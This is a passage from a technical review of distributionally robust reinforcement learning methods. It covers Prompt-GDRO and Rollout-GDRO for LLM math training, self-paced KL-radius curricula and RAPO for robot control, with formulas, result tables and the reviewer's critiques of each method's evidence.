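Here a group is a set of problems of similar difficulty. Panaganti and colleagues estimate how often at least one of eight answers to a problem is correct, and sort the problems into bins such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Problems change bins as the model improves. The first of two separate methods, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running average $S(z)$ of the loss in bin $z$ and multiplies the advantages by an exponential weight:

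$$S(z)\leftarrow(1-\beta)S(z)+\beta\,\bar\ell(z),\qquad A_j\leftarrow A_j\cdot\min\{e^{\eta S(z)},\,\omega_{\max}\}.$$

The method also limits $S(z)$ to a fixed range before taking the exponential. Exponential weights replace the worst bin's loss with a smooth approximation, $\tfrac1\eta\ln\sum_z e^{\eta L_z}$, which exceeds that loss by at most $\ln Z/\eta$. With ten bins ($Z=10$) and $\eta=5$, the difference is at most about 0.46.

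The second method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of answers per problem while keeping the average at four. The best number for bin $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_z}$, where $v_z$ is the variance of the training signal from one answer. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, giving them two and six answers instead of four each reduces the average variance from 1.25 to 1. The method doesn't know the variances in advance, so it approximates this rule by trial and error.

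Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 14,100 problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each run's best checkpoint answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

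The average gains across all test problems are 6.0 and 5.7 percentage points. The worst-group results come from a small separate study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an adversary that used fixed problem classes, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

It is unclear how well Prompt-GDRO's loss identifies the worst bin. The advantages for each problem sum to zero, so just after the model has generated its answers, their average contribution to the loss is also zero, leaving only a penalty for moving away from the original model. The loss can therefore be the same whether all the answers are wrong or half of them are right. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) similarly warns that complete failure on a task can look like perfect success, and sets the task weights from the rewards instead. In its experiments, however, almost all the weight quickly went to the worst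 task.

Over the later part of training, Prompt-GDRO's weights favoured bins where at least one of eight answers was correct 60–90% of the time. A worst-group adversary would instead favour the bin with the most failures. The favoured problems may be good for training because the model's answers to them differ in quality, whereas a problem it never solves gives no useful comparison. The higher average scores may therefore come from a better choice of training problems rather than from protection against a change in how often each kind of problem appears.

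### Increasing the radius during training

An adversary with a large radius can also make training unstable before the policy has learned much. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small radius and adjust it as the agent learns. Their adversary changes the transition model within a Kullback–Leibler radius $\rho$. For a given state and action, the worst-case value is

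$$r+\gamma\max_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\rho\Big\},$$

where the expectation uses the nominal model. The best $\beta$ measures how fast the worst-case next value falls as the radius increases, and a second neural network estimates it. If $\bar\beta_t$ is the average estimate, the radius changes by

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t-\lambda\Big[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\bar\beta_t+2\alpha(\rho_t-\rho_{\max})\Big],$$

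and the algorithm keeps the result between 0 and the target $\rho_{\max}$. The first term reduces the radius when extra robustness would be costly, and the second moves it towards the target. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which sets the step size, and $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the pull towards the target.

The radius may stop short of the target. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar\beta=0.01$, $\alpha=5$ and a target of 0.5, it settles at about 0.40. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this shortfall but also makes the radius increase faster, which loses some of the benefit of starting small. The paper's convergence theorem also includes an error that doesn't disappear with more training.

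Satheesh and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training, a fixed large radius, a steadily increasing radius, random variation of the training conditions and two existing curriculum methods. They used four simulated robots and five runs per method, and reported an average gain in return of 24.1%. The table gives the PPO results when the robots' physical parameters vary randomly by up to 10% or 50%.

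| Robot and variation | Ordinary PPO | Fixed large radius | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Walker2d, 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d, 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Humanoid, 10% | 133 | 132 | 216 |
| Humanoid, 50% | 127 | 128 | 215 |
| Hopper, 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper, 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |

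These are averages over random variations, so they don't show the return in the worst environment. The self-paced policies were better overall but not always less sensitive to change. When the variation increased from 10% to 50% on Walker2d, the self-paced policy kept 32% of its return and ordinary PPO kept 38%. On HalfCheetah, the self-paced policy kept 40% and ordinary PPO kept 26%.

The gains are also hard to attribute to the adversary. In the standard versions of these simulators, the state and action fully determine the next state, and a Kullback–Leibler adversary can't assign probability to any other state. The exact solution would therefore be the nominal value at every radius, with $\beta$ approaching zero. Unless training added randomness to the transitions, the gains must come from errors in the estimated $\beta$ or from other differences in training.

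### Reweighting simulators

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give the adversary several possible next states by using a collection of deterministic simulators with different physical parameters. Each simulator $k$ has a prior weight $u_k$ and a score $h_k$, the average estimated value of the next states it produces. The new weights favour simulators with low scores:

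$$w_k=\frac{u_k e^{-c h_k}}{\sum_i u_i e^{-c h_i}},$$

where the algorithm chooses $c$ so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior weights equals a fixed radius. With two equally weighted simulators and a radius of 0.1, the worse one gets a weight of about 0.72. It gets this weight whether its score is lower by 10 or by 0.01, so when two simulators are nearly tied, a small estimation error can reverse the weights. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores over time to reduce such changes.

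A second adversary works within each step. It uses the same worst-case formula as Satheesh and colleagues, with a network that estimates $\eta=1/\beta$ for each state and action. RAPO combines the two adversaries with PPO.

Kim and Sreenath define the robust objective as the worst weighted average of returns across simulators, each fixed for a whole episode. But their algorithm collects episodes in the nominal simulator and uses the weights only to sample possible next states for the value targets. Because it draws new samples at each step, it matches the resampled mixture in the heavy-traffic example, where the driver changes, rather than a persistent environment. Each score also covers only one step. If a heavier robot loses its balance gradually, its simulator may look harmless even though the full episode would end in a fall.

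Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with ordinary PPO, PPO with randomly varied simulators, RARL (which trains an opponent to disturb the robot) and EPOpt (which trains on the worst outcomes, much like conditional value at risk). On Walker2d, they trained with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal values and tested between 0.5 and 1.5 times. Over five runs, RAPO performed about as well as PPO within the training range and better than all four alternatives outside it. Removing either of RAPO's two adversaries made it less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

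In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a payload hanging from a cable along a set path. In the changed conditions, the payload weighed 0.5 kg instead of at most 0.25 kg, the cable was 1 m long instead of at most 0.5 m, and random disturbances could be twice as strong.

| Method | Crashes in changed conditions | Tracking error in changed conditions (cm) | Tracking error in training conditions (cm) |
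|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with varied simulators | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO added almost no tracking error in the training conditions and had much less than the other methods in the changed conditions. These errors are averaged only over flights that didn't crash, which probably favours the methods that crashed most often by excluding their hardest flights.

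The crash rates are less certain. The paper bases them on 20 flights, but rates of 12% and 16% would then mean 2.4 and 3.2 crashes. If RAPO did complete 20 flights without crashing, its true crash rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Twenty crash-free flights would be enough to distinguish RAPO from PPO but not from PPO with varied simulators.
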